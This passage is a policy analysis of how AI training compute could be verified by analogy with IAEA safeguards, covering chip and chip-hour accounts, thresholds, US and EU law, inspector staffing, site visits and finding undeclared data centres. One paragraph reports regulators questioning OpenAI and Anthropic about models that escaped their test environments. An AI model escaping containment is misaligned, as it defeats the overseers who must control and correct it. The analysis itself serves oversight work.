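Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, takes 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an AI equivalent of each. She considers how technically complex each tool would be, whether it would need international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt it, and whether it could start within about a year. She discusses three of them at length:

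| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | A public database of news, research papers, company announcements and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish more than the law requires, such as summaries of their compute use | Medium |
| Physical inventory listing | Data centres give a central authority a confidential list of their chips and other hardware | Low |

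The ratings mostly reflect whose consent each tool requires. Researchers could build the database without anyone's consent, while voluntary reports depend on developers agreeing to provide them. The hardware list gets a low rating because no international body has the power to demand one, although Krawec considers the idea sound.

For checking training compute, the three tools rank in nearly the opposite order of usefulness. News reports may reveal a new data centre, but they can't show what its chips did last month. A hardware list gives the number of chips, which both the balance and the sample require. It is also technically easy to produce, since any competent operator already knows what equipment it owns. A national regulator with the right law could demand such lists without waiting for an international body, so the low rating should not deter governments.

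### What could replace the significant quantity?

The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, a figure that can stay fixed because the physics of a bomb does not change. But the same amount of training compute can produce more capable models over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the operations needed to reach a given ability.

One response is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that took 10²⁵ operations to train could be matched three years later with 1.25 × 10²⁴. At the site with 100,000 chips, inspectors looking for such a run would have to sample about 740 chips instead of 93, which is still manageable. But the run would take only 0.4% of the site's chip-hours over the 90 days, so the standard error of the balance would have to fall from about 1% to 0.12%,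 which is stricter than the 0.2% the IAEA expects at uranium enrichment plants. Faster chips would make the problem worse, because the same run would take even fewer chip-hours.

Governments could instead let the threshold rise by defining a significant run as a fixed fraction of the largest known one. Shavit expects runs near the frontier to remain detectable with few samples. Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone can indefinitely prevent a given AI ability from spreading, and see verification as a way to understand the newest abilities and prepare defences before those abilities become widespread. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production or expensive research on algorithms, though the drawbacks would be considerable. A rising threshold keeps the inspectors' task manageable, but they would stop monitoring models that frightened governments a few years earlier,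 whereas the IAEA still safeguards plutonium after more countries learn to make it.

A cap on the number of chips each developer or country may own would avoid the problem of utilisation, since inspectors would only have to count the chips. But it would restrict harmless work as much as dangerous work, and the permitted chips would still become more useful each year as algorithms improved.

The most workable choice is probably a rising threshold for routine reporting and a separate goal for inspectors, measured in chip-hours. In the example, 10²⁵ operations correspond to about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 2.3 million on chips three times as fast. An inspectorate could publish such a figure for each type of chip and revise it every year, so that inspectors would know how large an unexplained gap they had to be able to detect.

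Inspectors would also need a goal for how soon to detect a secret run. If all 100,000 chips worked on one, they could complete 10²⁵ operations in just under three days. Shavit's calculations allow for detection up to 30 days after a run ends, by which time the developer could have copied the model to other computers. He suggests that inspectors could try to catch a run before it finishes by using a lower threshold and sampling chips continuously, but they would still have very little time to stop a three-day run.

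## Who would keep the compute accounts, and who would inspect them?

The companies that run data centres would have to keep the compute accounts, because nobody else has the records. A national authority could compile and check these accounts, and an outside inspectorate could check the authority. No country has built all of this for AI. As of late 2026, the European Commission has some of the powers a national authority would need, while American bills and pledges rely mostly on auditors the developers hire.

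### From the data centre to the inspectorate

The operator of a data centre would keep two records. One would list every AI chip by serial number, with the dates it arrived and left. The other would list every large job, with the customer, the chips it occupied and the chip-hours it used.

Developers often rent chips from a cloud company, so the authority can compare the two companies' records, much as the IAEA compares a shipper's figures with a receiver's. A developer that declared too little could not hide the gap without the cloud company's help. For example, if a cloud company bills a developer for 216 million chip-hours in a quarter but the developer declares only 195 million, 21 million chip-hours are missing. On chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, that is enough for about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU's threshold.

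If the developer owns the data centre, both figures come from the same company, so comparing them is worthless. The authority could still compare the chip list with the manufacturer's sales records, but it would have to visit these sites more often.

The national authority would also need operators' reports quickly. A large site can pass the EU's training-compute threshold in days, so monthly reports like those on nuclear material would come too late. Operators would have to declare large jobs daily, as some fuel plants already declare their shipments.

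*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a similar path. Auditors of the largest data centres would first receive anonymised reports on how companies use the centres. Regulators might then inspect the sites to check the reports, and an International AI Agency would eventually monitor compliance across countries. Belfield expected the United States to build on its existing requirement to report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order that imposed it in January 2025.

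The outside inspectorate could check either the companies or the governments that regulate them. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and their data centres, as the IAEA monitors nuclear plants. In 2023, Robert Trager and others proposed an organisation that would instead certify whole jurisdictions, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of developers above a compute threshold.

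Certifying jurisdictions would be cheaper and less intrusive, since inspectors could do much of the work by reading the regulator's files. But a government helping its own developer to cheat would make sure the files showed no violations. The inspectorate should probably rely on the files for most sites and send its own inspectors to a few chosen at random, where they would select and check the chips themselves.

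### What works without an outside inspectorate?

Operators and a national authority can do much of the accounting and inspection by themselves. The authority can require one method of counting training compute, check cloud companies' records against developers' records, and make unannounced visits. It can also fine or prosecute a company that lies, whereas the IAEA can only report a state to other governments.

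However, a national authority can do little to reassure a rival country. It may also be lenient with a developer that its government wants to succeed, and it is unlikely to inspect the government's own secret projects.

A more ordinary problem is that a developer can split a training run between data centres in several countries. If it performed 4 × 10²⁴ operations in each of three countries, each authority would see less than half of the EU's threshold, although the total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ would exceed it. The authorities would have to exchange their accounts to find the total. Two friendly governments could agree to do this without creating an inspectorate.

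Starting with these two levels makes sense because an outside inspectorate would have very little to verify until somebody kept the accounts. Euratom's accounts also came before the NPT. *Who Watches?*, a short study of arms control treaties by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, also recommends that governments begin by overseeing developers directly while they prepare for an international body.

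### What the law allows in late 2026

The main laws, bills and pledges differ in who does the inspecting and who pays. None of them creates accounts of chips and chip-hours.

| Law, bill or pledge | Who inspects | Who pays | Can the inspector check compute figures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | The Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints | The EU budget | Partly; it can demand documents, but has no chip accounts to compare them with |
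| FRONTIER Act (US bill), annual audit | An auditor the developer hires | The developer | Only where they bear on the developer's own safety framework |
| FRONTIER Act, continuing assessment of the largest developers | A licensed verifier the developer hires | The developer | Not required, though regulations could add it |
| White House accord (voluntary) | An outside auditor | Presumably the developer | Not among the main terms reported |

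The Commission has the strongest powers. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute they used in training, and the Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information in late August. They concerned safety, security, copyright and training data rather than compute. Under the Act, a developer that gives a misleading answer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

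The AI Office can evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient or to investigate systemic risks, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what it may request, including source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and any access that the developer's employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were testing.

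These powers are better suited to evaluating what a model can do than to checking how much compute was used to train it, because the developer may host the model at a different site from where it was trained, and the regulation does not mention training logs. The Commission could argue that the regulation's list of types of access is not exhaustive, or request the logs as documents. But it would still be relying on the developer's own account, with no register of chips against which to check that the account was complete.

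The Commission has already had this problem with safety incidents. In November 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. A regulator that depends on company reports will miss whatever a company hides or fails to notice.

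### Would the FRONTIER Act check compute?

The most detailed American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was still in committee in September, when Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. A "large" developer, with revenues above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years, must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenues above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, must also hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to assess whether its precautions are adequate.

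A developer does not have to state its training compute in either the registration form or the public report on each new model. Whether the law applies depends on this figure, which the developer calculates itself. If a developer with no other frontier model reported 9 × 10²⁵ internally when the true total was 1.1 × 10²⁶, it would have no auditor to find the error.

Congress could fix this by requiring every developer above a threshold such as 10²⁵ operations to report the figure. Public reports would be a better place for it than the registration form, because breaking the rules on public reports can cost up to $1 million a day. The penalty for false information on the form is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company spending $1 billion could easily afford.

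The bill also lets officials raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. They could exempt more developers as training runs grew, but could not extend the rules to smaller runs if better algorithms made those dangerous.

An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to an Energy Department programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A public body would test the models, but testing a finished model does not reveal how many operations went into training it.

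Some states have turned to private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of frontier developers, and California has a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help a developer or regulator find a qualified auditor, but it gives the auditor no right to enter a data centre. An audit law goes further, but auditors who check only a safety plan may never look at the chip logs. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on audits and verification. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 315 among the laws this clause is aimed at.

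The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these. The Associated Press reported that six technology companies had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. No court can enforce the accord, so a company could stop answering its auditor's questions about compute.

### Public inspectors or private auditors?

A private verifier with strong legal rights could see more than a public inspector working under a badly written law. The FRONTIER Act gives licensed verifiers a right to unredacted records, staff and systems, and requires them to report any material limit that a developer puts on them. In May 2026, before its powers applied, the European Commission was still negotiating for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Only the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate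 AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The institute had no legal power to demand access.

The independence of private auditors is harder to defend. The bill forbids a developer from tying its annual auditor's payment to the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. If six companies were large enough to need licensed verifiers and three firms shared the work equally, each firm would have two clients, and losing one would halve its business.

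Supporters think competition will improve the work. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for letting rival organisations refine their methods and the government revoke their licences if their work proves unreliable. The threat of revocation may well keep verifiers careful. However, a verifier can keep its licence after a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to search thoroughly for problems, but also to protect themselves by listing every problem they can imagine.

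People harmed by a model could rarely sue the verifier. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophic risks unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by "clear and convincing evidence". Few firms would do the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, so some protection is reasonable. But this immunity leaves the Commerce Department as almost the only body that can hold a careless verifier to account.

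The bill does better on publicity, since it requires a very large developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of each assessment within 30 days. Uuk (2026) complained in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* that the Commission's draft rules didn't require anyone to publish what evaluators found. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter AI regulation, but the complaint is fair, because citizens can't judge a public inspectorate that never reports its results.

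Both public and private inspection can be slow. The Commission sent its first requests within a month of gaining its powers, but was still analysing the answers in November. Private verification would take much longer to begin. Even if the FRONTIER Act became law in December 2026, officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have up to a year after the first licence became available to hire a verifier, so they could lawfully wait until the middle of 2028.

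The best argument for a public body is that it can see more than one company's compute accounts. A developer's private auditor could check all of the developer's own records without learning how many chip-hours it had bought from a cloud company under another name. To find out, someone has to collect the accounts of developers, cloud companies and chip manufacturers, and these companies would be foolish to give their trade secrets to a competitor's auditor.

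### Private experts under public authority

A public authority can keep the accounts and choose what to check while employing private specialists to do the checking. The EU has moved in this direction by allowing the Commission to appoint independent experts from a standing list to evaluate a model. These experts answer to the Commission rather than the developer.

Under the New York State Senate's text of a New York bill, a state office would accredit private verifiers and decide how much access developers must give them. The office could also bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for some time after they leave the verifier. These powers would improve on a registry alone because the office would control who does the verification and what they can see. But a verifier would still have divided loyalties if the developer chose and paid it.

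Governments could charge developers a fee and let the authority appoint the verifier, so that developers would pay for verification without choosing who does it. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee to cover registration costs, so extending it to inspections would not be radical. Developers could no longer pick a verifier they trust with their secrets, but they could still report a conflict of interest.

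In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, promised in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embed third-party evaluators in the company's offices. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI. An evaluator who works inside a company every day could notice a large training run while it was happening, which would be very useful when a run might take only three days.

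Arms control has a precedent for stationing inspectors on site. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Those inspectors had a right to be there under the treaty, but the evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI would depend on a promise that either company could withdraw, perhaps just when the evaluators found something embarrassing. Governments should write the companies' offer into law and have the authority appoint the evaluators and rotate them so that they don't become too close to the companies.

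### Who inspected under earlier treaties?

The Votkinsk example comes from *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. They examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Chennery and colleagues used the same data but count 31 agreements.

States inspected each other in 95% of the mechanisms in treaties between two countries. In treaties among several countries, an institution did the inspecting in 47% of cases, either a new body created by the treaty or an existing one such as the IAEA. The split was as follows:

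| Who inspects | Treaties between two countries | Treaties among several countries |
|---|---|---|
| The states themselves | 58 | 20 |
| An institution | 3 | 18 |
| Total mechanisms | 61 | 38 |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues see strong precedent here for an international AI inspectorate. They would create a new body, modelled partly on the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW, rather than give the IAEA the job. The precedent seems weaker than they suggest, because even in treaties among several countries, states inspected each other slightly more often than institutions inspected them. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent examples, because one treaty can contribute several.

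Institutions look more useful when one country suspects another of cheating. Chennery and colleagues found that institutions ran nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, but only 21% of mechanisms overall. Thirteen is a small number, but the pattern makes sense because an accused government can more easily dismiss its accuser's findings than a neutral body's.

If the first agreement on compute were between the United States and China, the record suggests each would send its own inspectors to the other. A wider treaty would need an institution, if only because fifty countries each inspecting the other 49 would require 2,450 separate arrangements.

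### Can a public inspectorate hire the right people?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. Senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Few private employers compete for nuclear inspectors, but an AI inspector skilled enough to find a hidden training run could easily get a job at an AI developer.

Higher salaries for inspectors would be affordable. Shavit estimates that checking the world's chips would take 232 inspectors, whose salaries would total about $30 million a year at $130,000 each, or $116 million at $500,000. The larger sum is about 4% of the price of 100,000 H100 chips at $30,000 each. Civil service pay scales are a bigger obstacle than the cost, since governments dislike paying an inspector more than a minister.

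Technicians can count chips, examine seals and read electricity meters after a few months' training, so the inspectorate would not need to pay everyone like an AI engineer. It would need a smaller number of specialists to judge whether AI training records were genuine, and it could borrow some of them from universities or hire them through private firms.

Keeping good people would be just as important. The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years' service, which brings in new people but, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, also forces out experienced ones. An AI inspectorate should avoid such a limit. If AI methods change every year or two, inspectors will need regular retraining, and a limit would force some to leave soon after they had retrained.

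The EU has started with a modest number of people. The AI Office gained 38 staff when enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, and a European Commission page lists a panel of 60 independent experts to support it. The Commission is also building secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The staff and experts have many other duties, so perhaps only a few could work on compute accounts.

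Rules against conflicts of interest make recruitment harder. The European Medicines Agency excludes experts employed by a drug company in the past three years, but Uuk warns that copying this rule now would leave too few qualified evaluators. Uuk would admit people directly from AI companies until August 2028, then exclude anyone with a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months. Evaluators would also have to wait 12 months after their appointment before taking a job with a developer.

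The Commission's final rules require experts to declare their interests, but the terms for experts in Article 3 include no waiting period before they can work for a company they evaluated. They should have included one, because an evaluator who hopes to work for the company soon has a reason to be lenient. To be fair, though, an inspectorate would have to compensate specialists for the waiting period. If it paid a specialist $500,000 for a one-year wait after three years' service, that would add about $167,000 to the annual cost of employing them.

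### How should refusals work?

An international inspectorate would probably have to let states refuse some inspectors, as the IAEA does. But the rules should make it hard for a government to remove the inspectors who understand its data centres best.

Suppose an inspectorate has 30 inspectors for one country, and six of them are specialists in large training clusters. The government wants to remove those six. Four possible rules would give different results:

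| Rule | What the government could still do |
|---|---|
| Silence counts as acceptance after ten days | Object to all six in one letter |
| No more than three refusals a year | Remove all six within two years |
| The government approves a pool once a year and cannot object in between | Strike out all six at the next yearly review, but not during a dispute |
| At least four specialists must remain until the government accepts replacements with the same skill | Remove two at once, then only exchange one specialist for another |

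Treating silence as acceptance would prevent delays but not deliberate refusals. The Additional Protocol's three-month period would also be too long for AI, since a developer could finish many training runs in that time.

A cap on refusals would not stop a government from refusing all the specialists. In the example, 24 inspectors would still remain after the government had done so. The cap would have to be close to zero to prevent this, and few governments would sign such an agreement.

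A pre-approved pool would have helped the IAEA in September 2023, when Iran removed inspectors during a dispute at the Board. The inspectorate could also choose teams from the pool by lot, so developers would not know whom to expect. But it should draw the specialists separately, because a random team of five from the pool of 30 would have no specialist about 30% of the time.

Protecting key skills addresses the problem most directly, but somebody has to decide who counts as a specialist, and a government might reject each replacement as unqualified. The inspectorate should decide, using criteria it publishes in advance. It would also need spare specialists to offer as replacements, which is another reason to pay them well.

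The best arrangement is probably a yearly pool of inspectors with a minimum number of specialists. A government with evidence of spying could ask the inspectorate to suspend an inspector immediately, giving its reasons in confidence, as long as someone with the same skill took over. This would leave the government some control without letting it choose inspectors who lack expertise.

### Should a company have the same right?

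A company should not be able to refuse a government inspector. A state can refuse individual IAEA inspectors because it admits them under a treaty that it might not have signed without that right. A company is subject to the law of the country where it does business, so it should have to accept the inspector the government sends, as a restaurant does with health inspectors.

Developers do have one serious worry, which is that an inspector could take a new training method, which might be worth billions, to a competitor. Until August 2028, Uuk's plan would let an engineer leave one developer and evaluate a rival's model the next day. After that, the engineer would need to wait only 13 months, since older ties would count only if they were with the developer under evaluation. These rules would help keep evaluators independent of the company they evaluate, but would do much less to protect its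 secrets from rivals.

The EU's final rules sensibly let a developer send the Commission reasoned observations about an expert's independence or qualifications, but leave the decision to the Commission. It can end the appointment in response to an objection only if the evidence proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria. That standard is fair for a vague complaint but too high when the expert recently worked for a direct competitor. Such an expert should not see the developer's trade secrets unless no one else can do the work. Whatever the objection, the inspection should continue with another expert while the authority considers it, or developers will object just to gain time.

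If the inspectors were international, the right to refuse would belong to the state, but a powerful developer might persuade its government to use it. The government should therefore have to tell the inspectorate, in confidence, whether a company had asked for the refusal and why.

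## What access would inspectors need to declared and undeclared data centres?

At a declared data centre, inspectors would need to see the chips, cables and power supply, and to leave some instruments in place. They would not need to see a model, its code or a customer's data. Undeclared data centres are much harder to inspect because somebody has to find them first. Governments could probably find an unconcealed site with 100,000 chips. A site with 1,000 chips looks ordinary from outside, but it could train a model above the EU's threshold in under ten months.

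### A visit to a declared site

Suppose a developer has declared a data centre with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, and has given the inspectorate a floor plan and a list of serial numbers. A visit might go like this:

1. The inspectorate gives 24 hours' notice. It names the site but not the racks that it will check.
2. The inspectors walk through the building with the floor plan. They look for rooms that are not on it and follow the main power and network cables to see where they lead.
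3. They count the racks and choose about 300 of the 12,500 servers by lot.
4. The operator's staff open each chosen server. The inspectors compare the serial numbers on the chips with the list and look for signs of tampering.
5. They examine the seals and cameras from the last visit and look for gaps in the recordings.
6. They pick some jobs from the log at random, and the operator has to show that the chips really did that work.
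7. They put any discrepancies to the operator, who can explain them before the inspectorate reports.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) include most of these checks in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, an early list of ten methods. They also warn that an operator might hide hardware or doctor the logs. Inspectors should therefore read serial numbers from the chips themselves rather than from a screen, because the operator controls the software that would display them.

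If the operator had secretly removed 125 full servers, or 1,000 chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the gaps. At ten minutes a server, checking the sample would take one inspector about six days, while checking all 12,500 servers would take 260. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also consider frequent full checks infeasible. They propose that inspectors check all the hardware once, then recheck small parts of it after repairs or a challenge, and make some random visits.

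Seals would work less well on servers than on nuclear material, because staff have to keep opening the servers. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a training run by Meta that had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day. Not every interruption means opening a server, but staff would soon break so many seals that a broken seal would no longer be evidence of tampering. It would be better to seal the spare-parts store, film the doors of each hall and require the operator to keep dead chips until an inspector has seen them. Baker and colleagues point out that data centres already have security cameras.

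### What are the strategic points?

A data centre has flows of chips, electricity and data, which suggests four equivalents of a nuclear plant's strategic points:

| Strategic point | What inspectors would install | What they could learn | What the operator could hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading dock and spare-parts store | Cameras and seals | Whether chips arrive or leave without a record | Other goods in the delivery |
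| Power supply to each hall | A sealed meter | Whether chips are working when the log lists them as idle | Each customer's consumption |
| Network links between halls and out of the building | A sealed device that records hashes of the traffic | Whether several halls are working on one large job | The traffic itself |
| Store of job logs | A device that keeps hashes of the logs | Whether anyone has changed a log since | Customers' names, code and data |

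All four are outside the chip, so they may be faster to deploy. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might build and install this kind of equipment after as little as several months of focused work, whereas chips with new built-in monitors would take years to spread. They admit that the cost and difficulty of putting devices on the networks of many data centres are still unclear.

A second power cable would bypass the meter, and the cameras would miss an unlisted room. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest checking a data centre's design for hidden rooms, as the IAEA checks the design of nuclear plants. Inspectors should do this during construction, while they can still see behind the walls.

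### What would stay covered?

An inspector cannot learn a model's weights by looking at the server that holds them. Harack and colleagues think it "exceedingly unlikely" that a visitor using only human senses would discover highly sensitive information, because they would see only the layout, the hardware and its connections. This seems mostly right, though a competitor might pay well to know how a developer connects 100,000 chips. The greater danger is an inspector with a device that can copy data or plant malicious software.

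Managed access could deal with both risks through a few rules:

- Inspectors bring no phones or storage devices. They use instruments that both sides have examined, and the instruments stay at the site.
- Only the operator's staff touch the servers.
- Staff switch off screens and cover labels that name a project. Customers appear in the log as numbers, which only the national authority can match to names.
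- Staff cover the cabling inside a rack unless the inspectors have a question about it.
- Weights, code and data go only to a secure computer that neither side controls alone, which reports whether the declared job matches the record.

Harack and colleagues would put that computer in a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Inspectors would trust a neutral site more easily than a room on the developer's premises, but the developer would have to send its most valuable files to it. A room on the developer's premises is probably the easier place to start.

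Inspectors could also try to work with less access. The *Summary* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, describes giving inspectors temporary access to sample workloads so they can learn which patterns of power and network use go with harmless jobs. They would then monitor from outside without seeing any code. MIRI concedes that a determined cheat could probably fool such methods.

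Belfield suggests that inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring. He notes that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s to protect their trade secrets. His limit would protect secrets well, but inspectors confined to a few racks would not find an undeclared room, so they should keep the right to walk through the whole building.

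### What can a visit add to remote monitoring?

Outsiders can already estimate a large data centre's capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry in the research organisation's directory, estimated in September 2026 that one site in Nebraska had computing power equal to 199,000 H100 chips and 237 MW of power for its computers. The estimate is based on satellite images, regulatory filings and the chips available at the time. But Epoch had to infer which four types of Google chip were inside, and it labels its guess about the user "speculative". 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports Epoch as saying that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it or how much. Inspectors could identify the chips in a day and use the site's log to identify its customers.

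Chips could also report their own location. Inspectors would send a chip a coded message, and the time it took to answer would put an upper limit on its distance. But Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location, so someone would still have to visit to confirm that the chip is where it should be and that nobody has opened it.

Inspectors cannot confirm that a chip works as claimed even by visiting the data centre. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. Nobody can prove that two chips are identical either, so inspectors would learn little about the rest by taking one apart.

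*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also quotes an assessment that the highest level of assurance, which would add destructive tests and constant monitoring for deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Both judgements can be right, because counting chips is much easier than detecting deliberate deception by a government.

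### How would anyone find an undeclared site?

Chip sales are the best place to start looking for undeclared data centres, because so few companies make advanced chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the essential lithography machines. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would collect several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. It argues that even classified government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels.

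Records already show who owns 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in the count that Koopmanschap and Barten use. They expect investigators to trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave roughly a million, enough for ten sites of 100,000 chips each. However, knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. A separate data set gives the locations of buildings that house only 15% of the chips, though its compilers looked only for large buildings.

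Cooling equipment can reveal the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* calls the massive chillers at large sites hard to hide, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts count cooling units and fans in satellite images to estimate a site's power. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this evidence fades as sites get smaller:

- A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat from a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on so small a building.
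- With 1,000 chips, it can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- With 100 chips, it fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

Electricity records could help inspectors find undeclared data centres, which draw power steadily day and night. Scher and Thiergart estimate that about 500 data centres exceed 10 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a range of 335 to 1,325. An inspectorate the size of the IAEA, which covers more than 1,400 sites, could visit them all. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, so the inspectorate would need other evidence to narrow the search. A government could also power a data centre off the grid. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, which an aircraft carrier reactor might supply.

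Staff may know about activity that satellites cannot detect. Wasil and colleagues propose paying informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. Three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million in total. Such rewards should work well against companies, but Harack and colleagues expect them to be much less effective against a government, which could staff a secret project entirely with loyal people.

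Intelligence agencies might find an undeclared project, but they often keep quiet to protect their sources. The draft treaty's suggestion of sharing electricity data is useful because governments give away less by sharing that data than by sharing intelligence.

### How small a site could they detect?

The studies differ partly because they assume different amounts of concealment:

| Study | What outsiders could detect | Main assumptions |
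|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | "Large-scale" infrastructure, with no figure | Governments combine several methods; disguised or divided sites may escape |
| Harack and colleagues | The rough scale of a data centre, but not what it computes | Developers can spread training over small sites with little loss |
| Teague and colleagues | An underwater site with 100,000 chips, mainly during construction and maintenance | Governments watch shipyards and cable-laying ships |
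| Koopmanschap and Barten, no concealment | Most sites down to about 10,000 chips, or 10 MW | Mainly satellite images |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, active concealment | Not every site, even between 10,000 and 100,000 chips | The owner disguises the site; some chips remain untraced |

Koopmanschap and Barten offer the most useful estimate because they give a number, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from a program that classified satellite images. In a test sample, the program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below, but four sites are too few to establish the size at which detection starts to fail. They acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

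Wasil and colleagues were probably too optimistic about using infrared images to find hidden data centres. They say the heat from chips is difficult to mask, but their own list of evasion techniques includes pumping it into a large body of water. Teague and colleagues, however, think a cheat would be unlikely to choose an underwater site, because a disguised industrial building would be much easier to build and repair.

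At 40% utilisation, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each could perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. A site with 1,000 of these chips would take 289 days to reach 10²⁵ and about eight years to reach 10²⁶. So satellites could be much more useful for enforcing a threshold of 10²⁶ than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

### The hard cases

Chips sold before a register exists would be the largest gap at first. Wasil and colleagues note that these chips have no built-in way to report, so governments would have to retrofit them or phase them out. A government could let owners declare old chips without penalty until a fixed date, then treat any large undeclared stock as a violation. If the register captured every new chip, the hidden stock could not grow, though it could still become more dangerous as algorithms improved.

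Smugglers would need only a small share of chips to equip undeclared data centres. If 1% of four million chips went missing in a year, the 40,000 lost chips could fill four sites, each about as small as satellites can identify. Wasil and colleagues propose checking customs data for regions that import more chips than their declared sites need. They also cite American checks on exported defence equipment, which officials carry out before granting a licence and after delivery. The register should list the serial numbers of missing chips so that an inspector who finds one can tell it came from a lost shipment.

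Scher and Thiergart worry about secret training spread over sites of about 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, yet each would use only about 5 MW. But a cheater would need twenty buildings, twenty power supplies and more staff. If each site had an independent 10% chance of discovery, inspectors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. At 2% each, that falls to 33%. After finding one site, inspectors might be able to trace the others through its network links and purchase records.

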